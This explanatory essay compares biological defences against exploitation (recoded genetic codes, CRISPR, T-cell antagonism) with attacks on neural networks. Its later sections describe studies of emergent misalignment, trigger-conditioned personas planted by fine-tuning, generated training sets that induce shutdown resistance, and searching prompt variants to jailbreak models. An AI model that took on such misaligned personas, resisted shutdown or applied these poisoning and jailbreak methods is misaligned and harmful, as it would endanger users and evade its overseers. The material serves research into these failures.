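The genetic code, which nearly all organisms share, is probably the most widely shared interface in biology. Genes specify proteins in three-letter units called codons, and small molecules called transfer RNAs, or tRNAs, match codons to the 20 amino acids from which cells build proteins. *Organisms with alternative genetic codes resolve unassigned codons via mistranslation* points out that sharing a code allows viruses to exploit a host's protein machinery. It also allows plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, to do the same. Plasmids often carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance. If Csete and Doyle are right, a bacterium with a different code should be hard to hijack.

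Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge built such a bacterium from *E. coli*. There are 64 codons for 20 amino acids, so many codons are synonyms. The researchers replaced two of the codons for the amino acid serine, and one of the three that mark the end of a protein, with synonyms throughout the genome. They then deleted the molecules that read those three codons. Ordinary viruses still need the codons, so their protein production stalls at the first one. *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* (Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strain resists a broad range of viruses and also a plasmid that uses the standard code.

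However, Nyerges and colleagues (2023) found that many other viruses could infect the strain. Truong (2023), in *An artificial protein translation language makes bacteria resistant to viruses*, explains that these viruses carry their own tRNAs and so bring the old code with them. Nyerges and colleagues then added tRNAs that read the two serine codons as leucine. The bacterium's own genes don't contain these codons, so its proteins are unaffected, but an invading virus gets leucine in many places where it needs serine.

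Zürcher and colleagues confirmed that reassigning the codons stopped two viruses that carry their own serine tRNA. But the protection did not last, because the engineered tRNAs were on a plasmid that the bacteria did not need when no viruses were present, and a growing share of the bacteria lost it. After six rounds of growth, each about 12 hours long, the viruses could infect the population again. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote a gene for antibiotic resistance in the new code and grew the bacteria with the antibiotic, so that any cell that lost the new code died. These populations stayed resistant to the viruses.

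The altered code makes any gene that relies on the reassigned codons hard to use, whether the gene is harmful or would help the bacterium survive. This is an advantage for a factory that grows bacteria to make drugs, but wild bacteria get much of their ability to adapt from foreign genes. Recoding narrows the set of organisms with which a bacterium can exchange genes, though bacteria with the same altered code can still read one another's genes.

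An imperfect barrier can block some invaders and let others through. Reassigning the codons stopped the two viruses completely, but only reduced the transfer of a plasmid that carried its own serine tRNA. Zürcher and colleagues suggest this is because a virus like these needs at least 62 of its own genes to work, whereas a plasmid needs very few. The barrier therefore favours simple invaders over complicated ones, and a simple plasmid can be harmful.

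Viruses may also adapt to a modified genetic code. Some yeasts read the codon CTG in a non-standard way, and Zürcher and colleagues mention a virus of these yeasts that has eliminated all but one CTG from its genome. *Virus-host co-evolution under a modified nuclear genetic code* reports that modified codes have evolved at least 34 times in nature, and some biologists have proposed that they evolved as a defence against viruses. An engineered code gives viruses less opportunity to adapt gradually. The two viruses that Zürcher and colleagues tested use the affected codons more than 1,000 times, so they would need many mutations at once. The researchers have not yet grown recoded bacteria and viruses together for long enough to see what evolves.

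### Immunity that blocks useful genes

About half of bacterial species have a more selective defence called CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of DNA from past invaders and destroys any incoming DNA that matches them. Because it recognises particular sequences, it could in principle block viruses and admit useful plasmids. But a match shows only that the DNA is familiar, not whether it would help the cell now.

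Jiang, Maniv and colleagues tested what happens when the two conflict in *Dealing with the Evolutionary Downside of CRISPR Immunity* (2013). They used a strain of the skin bacterium *Staphylococcus epidermidis* whose CRISPR system targets a plasmid that carries resistance to the antibiotic mupirocin. They mixed these bacteria with others that had the plasmid, then added mupirocin so that only cells that had acquired the plasmid could survive. CRISPR reduced the transfer rate 1,000- to 10,000-fold. In a typical run, about 20 cells per millilitre acquired the plasmid, compared with tens of thousands when the recipients had no working CRISPR memory.

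Viruses usually escape CRISPR by mutating the sequence it recognises, and the researchers expected the plasmid to do the same. However, in all 111 surviving strains analysed, the plasmid's target sequence was unchanged and the bacterium had lost its immunity to the plasmid. Half had lost the whole CRISPR region, in some cases along with more than a tenth of the genome. Only six had lost just the part of the memory that matched the plasmid. In the other 105, the mutations also removed protection against viruses, so most of these strains gained one useful plasmid but lost a large part of their immunity.

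The population gave up much less. More than one cell in 10,000 had already lost its immunity before the plasmid arrived, and in the laboratory these cells often grew as well as the rest. The population could therefore resist viruses and still contain a few members able to accept new genes. Properties that conflict within an individual can coexist in a population, as robustness and novelty do in RNA.

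If bacteria often lose CRISPR and regain it, its effect on gene exchange might be small over long periods. Gophna and colleagues (2015) looked for such an effect by comparing bacterial genomes. *The Clustered Regularly Interspaced Short Palindromic Repeat System and Argonaute* explains that they used the length of the stored memory to estimate how active the system was. They found no evidence that CRISPR reduces the acquisition of foreign genes over evolutionary time, and genomes without CRISPR even contained fewer viral genes on average. But Wheatley and MacLean (2020), in *CRISPR-Cas systems restrict horizontal gene transfer in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that strains of that species with active CRISPR had smaller genomes and less inserted foreign DNA.

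*Timescale and genetic linkage explain the variable impact of defense systems* (Liu, Botelho and Iranzo, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers compared more than 19,000 genomes from 197 species and examined seven kinds of defence, including CRISPR. In most species, defences had little overall effect on gene transfer. But defences often arrive on the mobile DNA that they are supposed to keep out. More than 95% of the gains of a defence occurred on a branch of the family tree where the bacteria also gained mobile DNA, compared with 71% expected by chance. A lineage that has just acquired a defence therefore tends to look unusually open to foreign genes. Reduced gene transfer was more common among lineages that had kept a defence for a long time, but an average over all lineages would largely hide this reduction.

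Sometimes CRISPR even increases gene exchange. Viruses occasionally pick up DNA from one bacterium and deliver it to another. *CRISPR-Cas-Mediated Phage Resistance Enhances Horizontal Gene Transfer by Transduction* reports that, in experiments, CRISPR protected bacteria from the ordinary viruses in a mixture, so more bacteria survived to receive the bacterial genes that other virus particles carried.

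Plasmids can also make a successful defence harmful. Some carry genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote. If CRISPR destroys such a plasmid after both have begun to be made, the antidote runs out first and the toxin harms the cell. *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations* describes an *E. coli* experiment in which this effect made immunity a disadvantage, even though carrying the plasmid was also a burden.

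### How weak molecules mislead T cells

Viruses and plasmids supply genes that the cell then uses. Changing only what a cell senses can also mislead it, which is closer to what an adversarial image does to a classifier. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) works out how close the similarity is.

T cells are immune cells that check for infection by testing molecules on the surfaces of other cells. A molecule that binds to a receptor is called a ligand. Foreign ligands tend to stay bound longer than the body's own, so the binding time, τ, indicates whether a ligand is foreign. The T cell should respond if any ligands have a binding time above some threshold. But it has access only to totals over its many receptors, not to individual binding times. If it simply added up binding times, 10,000 of the body's own ligands with τ = 0.1 would produce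 a larger total than 100 foreign ligands with τ = 6.

In the models that Rademaker and colleagues study, the cell solves this problem with two chemical signals that work against each other. A ligand that stays attached starts a series of chemical changes to the receptor, and few ligands with short binding times stay long enough to reach the later steps. The number of receptors that reach step n is proportional to τⁿ. A late step, N, activates the cell, and an earlier step, m, suppresses it. The response is the ratio of the two:

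T(N,m) = Σ kᵢLᵢτᵢᴺ ÷ Σ kᵢLᵢτᵢᵐ

Here Lᵢ is the number of ligands of type i, τᵢ is their binding time and kᵢ is the rate at which they attach. If all the ligands are of one type, k and L cancel, and the response is τ to the power N − m, which depends only on the binding time.

The cancellation fails when the ligands differ. Ligands with short binding times add almost nothing to the top of the fraction but may add a lot to the bottom, so they can keep foreign ligands from activating the cell. Biologists call this antagonism. The table shows the response to 100 foreign ligands with τ = 6, first alone and then with two kinds of additional ligands. In all cases, k = 1. To make the models comparable, the table gives each response as the binding time that a single type of ligand would need to produce it. Suppose the cell responds if this binding time is above 5.

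| Model (N, m) | Foreign ligands alone | With 1,000 ligands at τ = 0.1 | With 300 ligands at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6.00 | 0.64 | 4.50 |
| (2, 1) | 6.00 | 5.16 | 4.67 |
| (4, 2) | 6.00 | 5.99 | 4.96 |

In the (1, 0) model, the response is the average binding time. A thousand weak ligands lower it from 6 to 700/1,100, or 0.64, and 21 are enough to silence the cell. Silencing the (2, 1) model would take about 1,200 weak ligands. The (4, 2) model, whose response curves are closest to those of real T cells, would take nearly 160,000, but a T cell has only about 30,000 receptors. Yet 300 ligands with a binding time just below the threshold silence all three models. In experiments on T cells, too, the strongest antagonists have binding times just below the threshold. Biologists have proposed that HIV escapes the immune system partly by mutating its proteins into antagonists of this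 kind.

The weakness comes from dividing by the second total. This division keeps variation in the number of harmless ligands from triggering the cell, but it also lets those ligands affect the cell's response to foreign ones.

### The match with adversarial images

A standard way to make an adversarial image is to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the classifier's score for the correct answer, then change every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. Each change has little effect on its own, but an image may have thousands of pixels, and the effects add up.

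Rademaker and colleagues applied the same method to the (1, 0) model, treating each receptor's binding time and attachment rate as pixels. The most harmful small change shortens all the binding times a little and puts a very weak ligand on every empty receptor, much as an attack on a picture adds faint speckle to its blank background. With L real ligands, R empty receptors and a maximum change of ε to any one quantity, the response falls by a fraction of about (εR/L) ÷ (1 + εR/L). If L = 100, R = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, then εR/L = 1 and the response halves, although no single quantity has changed by more than 0.01.

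The similarity is mathematical, in that both systems combine many small contributions into one score, and an attacker can change the score a lot by pushing every contribution in the same direction. But the match is exact only for the simplest model, which describes some responses to smells better than it describes T cells. Very weak ligands have little effect in the (4, 2) model.

### A defence copied from cells

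T cells resist weak ligands because each additional chemical step reduces their influence relative to ligands that stay attached. Rademaker and colleagues gave a similar filter to a small neural network that distinguished handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Before the network saw an image, they replaced each pixel's brightness x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with

xᴺ ÷ (xᴺ + θᴺ)

With N = 5 and θ = 0.5, a black background pixel that an attack has raised to 0.2 comes out at 0.01. A white pixel that the attack has lowered to 0.8 comes out at 0.91. The filter erases most of the attack and keeps the digit. The network systematically misread the altered digits without the filter. Once the filter was added, the network's score stayed nearly flat as one digit gradually turned into the other, then changed suddenly around the halfway point, where people also see the digit change.

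The filter works well partly because the pixels of these digits are mostly close to black or white. Around a brightness of 0.5, it makes small changes about two and a half times larger, so it could strengthen an attack on a photograph full of mid-greys. Rademaker and colleagues accept that their method relies on a single scale, like binding time, that separates signal from noise. They suggest that a network for more complicated images would first have to learn a suitable scale.

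They also tried a different attack on networks with this filter and a second one that averaged neighbouring pixels. This attack turned a few pixels fully on or off, starting with those that affected the score most, until the network changed its answer. It still succeeded, but the images no longer looked clearly like the original digits. A 0 being changed into a 1 looked like the Greek letter φ, and an image between a 6 and a 9 looked like a 5. The network misidentified the original digit, but a person who saw only the altered image could not have identified it either.

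The cell models change in a similar way. When m is above 2, the response hardly changes with the binding time of very weak ligands, so an attacker working in small steps gets almost no guidance. In the simulations, reaching the threshold took 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps as when m was below 2. Ligands close to the threshold remained effective, but these are hard to classify in any case. François and colleagues had earlier proved that some antagonism is unavoidable if a cell treats all receptors alike and responds to the quality of ligands regardless of their quantity. Their proof covers only this narrow kind of decision-maker, and it doesn't imply that the antagonism must come from ligands that are easy to tell apart from foreign ones.

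### The price of resisting exploitation

The T cell's filter may also have a drawback. As T cells mature, the body keeps only those that respond to some of its own ligands. Rademaker and colleagues suggest that this need for sensitivity favours a lower m, while resistance to antagonists favours a higher one. In smell, a strong influence from weak ligands may be useful because it helps receptors work over a wide range of odour concentrations. The best level of resistance therefore depends on how often weak inputs carry information the organism needs.

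In biology, then, resisting exploitation sometimes requires giving up openness, but not as a general law. Defences that act on the shared format, such as an altered genetic code, reduce openness the most because everything useful arrives in that format too. CRISPR harms a cell greatly when it targets a plasmid the cell needs, but much less when it targets only viruses. The T cell's filter can block the easiest attack while leaving the response to foreign ligands almost intact, because binding time separates most harmless ligands from dangerous ones. An organism can be both open and hard to exploit to the extent that it can measure a difference like this that parasites cannot easily fake.

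## What carries over from genomes to neural networks

Genomes and neural networks both form through many small corrections, and both can work in conditions that played no part in forming them. In genomes this ability depends on evolvability, and in networks it is called generalization. Researchers have used simulated evolution to test how similar evolvability and generalization are.

### Evolvability as generalization

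The logic circuits that Kashtan and Alon evolved adapted within a few generations when selection returned to an earlier task. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) tested whether such circuits also adapt faster to new tasks. One target was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is on. Every 20 generations the target changed to a similar one, such as (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z), where EQ means that both inputs are the same. This change reverses the correct output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but after a few thousand generations the circuits usually adapted to it with one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved for one fixed target needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations.

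The researchers then mixed equal numbers of both kinds of circuit and set a target that was new to all of them. When the target combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the circuits with a varied past took over in about 75% of runs. In a parallel experiment with RNA molecules, the figure was 68%. When one part of the target was itself new, circuits with a varied past still won about 70% of runs, but RNA molecules with a varied past had no advantage. When the target was a random function, neither kind of circuit had an advantage, so a varied past helped the circuits only with targets built like the old ones.

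In Wagner's simulations, populations found new structures by spreading out over a neutral network. The populations that Parter and colleagues evolved under changing targets were less varied than those with a fixed target, and they sat at the edge of their neutral network, close to the networks of earlier targets. A few positions in the genome acted as triggers, where a single mutation turned one whole part of the phenotype into a different, working part. In the circuits, a mutation changed other parts about a fourteenth as much as its own part under changing targets, compared with about a third as much under a fixed target.

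The tradeoff was lower robustness, since more mutations now changed the phenotype. A trigger has the same effect whatever sets it off, so a genome that is ready for useful change might also be easy for an adversary to redirect. The simulations did not test this because they included no adversary.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue that evolution and machine learning follow the same principles, so what improves generalization in one should improve it in the other. They evolved networks of genes that regulate one another, with the strengths of the interactions corresponding to a neural network's weights. Each network developed into a pattern, which the researchers drew as an insect. The insect had four features, such as a pair of wings, and each feature could take two forms. Selection favoured three insects in turn from a family of eight, and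 the researchers used the other five to test whether the networks had learned what the family had in common.

When the favoured insect changed every two generations, the networks evolved to produce a compromise that matched none of the three favoured insects. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first. At rates in between, they produced all three and, less often, three new members of the family. But they also over-fitted, meaning they learned the training examples in so much detail that they did worse on new ones. Their match with the three favoured insects kept improving, while their match with the whole family improved at first and then got worse.

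Kouvaris and colleagues tried three standard remedies from machine learning, each in a biological form.

| Remedy in machine learning | Biological form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to the training examples | A target that varies slightly at random | Over-fitting came later, but still came |
| Penalising large weights | A cost that rises with the strength of each interaction | The match with the whole family stopped getting worse but stayed imperfect |
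| Penalising the number of weights | The same pressure on every interaction, strong or weak, which removes the weak ones | The networks produced all eight insects |

The last remedy suits this problem particularly well, because the four features vary independently and a good network needs few connections between them. But if the penalty were too strong, a network could not learn even the three examples.

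Over-fitted systems generalize too little, but language models can also generalize too far. For example, training on old bird names made one model write as if it were the 19th century. The simulations could not show this kind of failure, because every insect in the family counted as a success. The simulations are good evidence that evolvability can be a form of generalization, but they do not show whether a system can generalize only in the ways its designers want.

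### Weights or prompts as the genotype

There are two ways to apply the idea of a genotype to a neural network. The first is to treat the weights as the genotype and the function the network computes as the phenotype. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it corresponds to mutation.

Different weights can produce the same function. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, the output stays the same, so a layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) drew random weights for a small network with seven on–off inputs. Such inputs allow about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, so if all were equally likely, the draws would almost never repeat one. Some functions came up often, however, and these tended to be simple. RNA has a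 similar bias, in that most sequences fold into a few structures.

Equivalent networks also seem to be connected. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained networks from different starting points and found curved paths between their weights along which accuracy hardly fell. However, networks with the same accuracy can respond differently to untested inputs. A folding program predicts the whole structure of an RNA sequence, but no test covers everything a language model might do. Researchers can therefore call a change to a model's weights neutral only for the behavior they have tested.

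Frank (2023) suggests in *Robustness and complexity* that when a system corrects the errors of its parts, selection on each part weakens, so the parts can decay or drift, and new layers of control build up on top of them. He thinks this may explain why so many factors regulate each gene, and compares the resulting dense wiring to that of deep neural networks. Dense wiring may have sped up adaptation in cells, just as it improved learning in machines. But Frank admits that convincing biological examples are hard to find, and his best example comes from computer hard drives.

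The other way is to treat prompts as the genotype and responses as the phenotype. The model then determines which response each prompt produces, as the physics of folding determines which shape each RNA sequence takes. Harmless rewordings that leave the response essentially unchanged make up a neutral network. A jailbreak is a version of a forbidden request that lies outside the network of prompts the model refuses.

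Wagner's distinction between one sequence and a whole structure carries over quite directly to prompts. A model can give the same answer however a question is worded and still give very different answers to different questions, so robustness and variety need not conflict. But the physics of folding never changes, whereas training changes the model and therefore its responses to many prompts at once.

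### Random noise and narrow training

If fine-tuning were like mutation, its effects should resemble those of random changes to the weights. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that popular open models stayed as safe as before when the random change was small, but beyond a certain size their safety collapsed in a single step. Their performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually from the start. The paper calls the region where safety stays constant a "safety basin". In biological terms, a safety-trained model sits among many neighbours that are equally safe.

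Training on harmful examples can take a model out of the basin, although *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that mixing in safe examples can keep it inside. *AsFT* (2025) describes the basin as narrow and uneven. The weights can move far in the direction that safety training took them and the model will stay safe, but harmful training pushes them mostly at right angles to that direction. A random step spreads over billions of weights, so it hardly moves the model in any one harmful direction.

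Researchers can estimate the size of a model's basin by changing its weights in, say, 100 random directions. Models with larger basins needed more harmful data before their safety failed, so tolerance of random change is still informative. But the estimate is an average over random directions, and whoever picks the training data can choose the direction in which the weights change.

Training data can make a model give malicious answers without containing anything as obvious as instructions for making a weapon. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions, and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. It suggested that AI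 should enslave humans, and that someone tired of her husband should bake him muffins with antifreeze. Without this training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help to identify the cause. Models that learned to answer the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned. Models that learned to write the flawed code for users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, did not become misaligned on the standard questions either. Practice in writing flawed code was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment on those questions. The misalignment seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the character of whoever gave them.

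Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) obtained the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. Under a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley's, the rate was 17.7% after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct advice produced no misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training.

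Wang and colleagues also found that, among models large enough to answer coherently, misalignment generally increased with size. This may be because larger models generalize from fewer examples. If so, the ability that makes them useful also makes them easier to corrupt through their training data. The finding does not show that larger models are easier to manipulate through a prompt.

Much smaller sets of examples can change a model's behavior. The 90 harmless answers that fit Hitler's biography were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, and each of the 90 answered a question that included the same unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues report that when a question included this instruction, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the instruction, the models behaved normally.

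These experiments show that fine-tuning is a poor match for mutation. Mutations are random, but training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples, even when nobody intends harm, as in Betley's discovery. The experiments did not compare random and trained changes of equal size, so they do not show exactly how much the direction matters.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

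Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made such answers rarer.

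They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including bad ones. Making a bad character more prominent is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but that character also does many other bad things. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features become weaker during the harmful training, and that restoring them can realign the model. The character influences some answers more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would receive misaligned answers.

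A mutation can affect several traits at once, which biologists call pleiotropy, and fine-tuning often has similar effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts and training to strengthen 24 traits in language models, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. The average side effect was typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. Strengthening some harmless traits had worrying side effects. For example, fine-tuning on cooperative answers made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Models also changed in ways that did not depend on the trait, and one model drifted back towards its state before it became an assistant.

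Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, investigated whether developers can teach a behaviour on one subject without spreading it to others. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on it and on other subjects, such as home repairs. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

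Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β indicates how readily the behaviour spreads. For a given pair of subjects, different models mostly fell near the same line.

Changing the length or speed of training, or penalising large weights, mostly moved a model along its line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Changing only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope. In one comparison, β was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% on the trained subject, unsafe answers on another subject that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the higher slope and about 26% with the lower.

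This is a modest version of what modularity does for organisms. Restricting the change to the last layers did not work for every behaviour. Excessive flattery spread about equally whichever layers the researchers changed, and almost as much as if the training had covered every subject.

How widely a learned behaviour spreads also depends on the training context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned a behaviour while playing a role, such as a "Competitor". The behaviour spread more widely if the researchers had first trained the model to respond in that role much as it normally would. When the behaviour was gaming a test, the measure of how narrowly it was confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Learned behaviour seems to stay within a role better when the role is more separate from the model's usual character.

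### Remedies that leave a hidden change

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Mixing good examples into the training data from the start can also keep the rate on standard questions near zero.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies often leave the misalignment in place but make it depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to write them in a format resembling code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The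 model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry.

Further training on good examples worked better. After 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding format, still about ten times the rate without it.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the model an innocent reason for the bad behaviour during training, so that the behaviour does not become part of the model's usual character. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Many also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different instruction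 worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back, so the method's reliability depends heavily on the wording.

Adding clean data can even create a problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 208 outdated bird names, varying the wording of the requests to make 600 examples, all from a user called Michael. Afterwards, at most 10% of the answers to Michael's general questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for birds and received current names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in the other, but stayed low for other users. When the researchers used only 100 outdated examples and kept the total number of examples the same, the rate in the second model was 7.7%.

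Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, in which the strength of the old-fashioned style is the sum of a contribution b from being asked about birds and a contribution m from the name Michael. The outdated examples alone require only that b + m = 1, and training tends to assign most of that total to b. A general question from Michael does not mention birds, so the style hardly appears. Adding the clean examples forces b to 0, so m = 1, and the model learns to use the old style whenever Michael asks a question on any topic.

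Like the neutral mutations that Wagner described, fine-tuning can leave a model's answers to standard questions unchanged but alter the effect of a later change, in this case a small change to the prompt. These models had learned to behave differently when the prompt mentioned the sea or a user's name, although such a rewording should be harmless.

Measurements inside a model can sometimes detect such a change earlier. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on their test.

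### Random change and chosen change

The main limit to the analogy is that mutations are random, whereas an adversary chooses its changes. But an adversary can also search using random variation, which becomes dangerous when something selects the harmful variants and builds on them.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with training data. One of its methods imitated evolution. It generated descriptions of possible training sets, kept those that came closest to producing an unwanted behaviour while looking ordinary, varied them and repeated the process. This method and three others produced 6,575 training sets for eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The largest earlier collection the paper lists had 39. Many of the sets also affected models of other sizes and from other developers, although the search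 had used only one small model.

The side effects were hard for people to foresee. Given 64 of the training sets, machine-learning researchers identified the resulting behaviour 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. Ye and colleagues want to use the collection to build tools that check data before training, and this result suggests that they could work better than human reviewers.

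Influenza is an example of the same kind of search. The virus carries a surface protein that the immune system learns to recognise. Koelle, Cobey and colleagues (2006) modelled how this protein changes in *Epochal Evolution Shapes the Phylodynamics of Interpandemic Influenza A (H3N2) in Humans*. For years at a time, the viruses accumulate mutations that make little difference to recognition, so they become genetically varied while people's immunity still works. Eventually one of them reaches a sequence from which a further mutation lets it escape immunity, and its descendants replace the rest. Van Nimwegen (2006) titled a commentary on the idea *Influenza Escapes Immunity Along Neutral Networks*. The neutral network helps the virus find a way to infect people who had been immune.

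The same could be true of prompts. Suppose that one in 1,000 independent versions of a forbidden request gets past a model's training. Someone who tries 1,000 versions then has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. Similarly, a more varied population is more likely to contain an individual that can adapt. But variety in prompts helps the attacker rather than the model, and the attacker can also learn from failed attempts what to try next.

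A model that refuses a request in many different wordings is safer for ordinary use, but those wordings also give a persistent attacker many starting points. This is an inference from the analogy, and neither the influenza research nor the fine-tuning experiments test it. It also assumes that some of the refused wordings are close to one that succeeds. In RNA, most common structures are a single mutation away from one another because of how molecules fold. Nothing in biology implies that refusals and forbidden answers must be similarly close. If a model's training kept them far enough apart, more starting points would not help an attacker who could make only small changes.

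### Other limits of the analogy

Populations can tolerate failures that a deployed model cannot. In the CRISPR experiments, a few bacteria without immunity allowed the population to acquire a useful plasmid, and the population could survive the deaths of some of the others. A company usually runs many copies of one model with the same weights, so a prompt that works against one copy will usually work against them all. Running several different models could restore some of the variety found in a population, but if an attacker could choose which one to address, the risk would depend on the weakest model.

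A model, however, can pick up a new task from the prompt without changing its weights. The trade-off between robustness and novelty in a single genotype therefore does not show that making a model's weights harder to corrupt must make the model less versatile.

Training is also much more efficient than selection. Kouvaris and colleagues base their comparison on earlier work showing that selection changes the interactions in their kind of gene network in a way that is mathematically equivalent to learning. But selection depends on mutations arising and some individuals doing better than others, and some of their simulations ran for 24 million generations. Training uses each batch of examples to calculate how to adjust all the weights at once. This is why Wang and colleagues could reverse most of the visible misalignment in a few dozen steps, and why a small set of bad examples can do so much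 damage.

Engineers can also undo mistakes more completely. Frank points out that organisms often cannot drop an added layer of protection because other parts have come to depend on it, whereas engineers can discard a design and start again. A developer who discovers a harmful change to a model's weights can restore an earlier copy. Restoring the weights does not help against crafted inputs, which do not change them. Whether every ordinary input must have a harmful variant close to it is a question of geometry, which researchers have studied most thoroughly in image classifiers.

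## Whether accurate image classifiers must be easy to fool

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. The classifier is easy to fool if most pictures lie close to a region with the wrong label. Distance in this space has an exact definition, which has let researchers prove theorems about whether accurate classifiers must be easy to fool.

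Standard accuracy is the share of new pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed within a fixed limit. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the usual limit lets the attacker change each color value in a picture by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, includes for comparison one undefended network with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

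The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, L measures the error, and the maximum is over all changes δ within the limit. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum. With this defence, an attack program searches at each step for the change to each picture that raises the error most, and training then reduces the error on the altered pictures. Networks trained this way resisted attacks much better but often labelled unaltered pictures less accurately, and researchers began to ask whether that loss of accuracy was avoidable.

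### A task in which accuracy rules out robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose every example is a cat or a dog, and one strong clue points to the right animal 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, each a number that averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 around that average.

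A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has an expected value of 0.03 for a cat and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that answers "cat" whenever this average is positive is therefore right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker lowers every weak clue by 0.06, far less than its normal variation, the expected average for a cat falls to −0.03, and the same classifier recognises only 0.13% of cats.

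A cleverer classifier would not solve the problem. After the attack, a cat whose strong clue is right looks exactly like an ordinary dog whose strong clue is wrong. Such dogs make up 5% of dogs, so a classifier that mislabels only 1% of dogs can call at most a fifth of them cats. It can therefore recognise at most a fifth of the attacked cats that look the same. These make up 95% of cats, and 95% × 1/5 = 19%. (It could recognise some of the other attacked cats instead, but only by mislabelling many more dogs for each cat it gained.)

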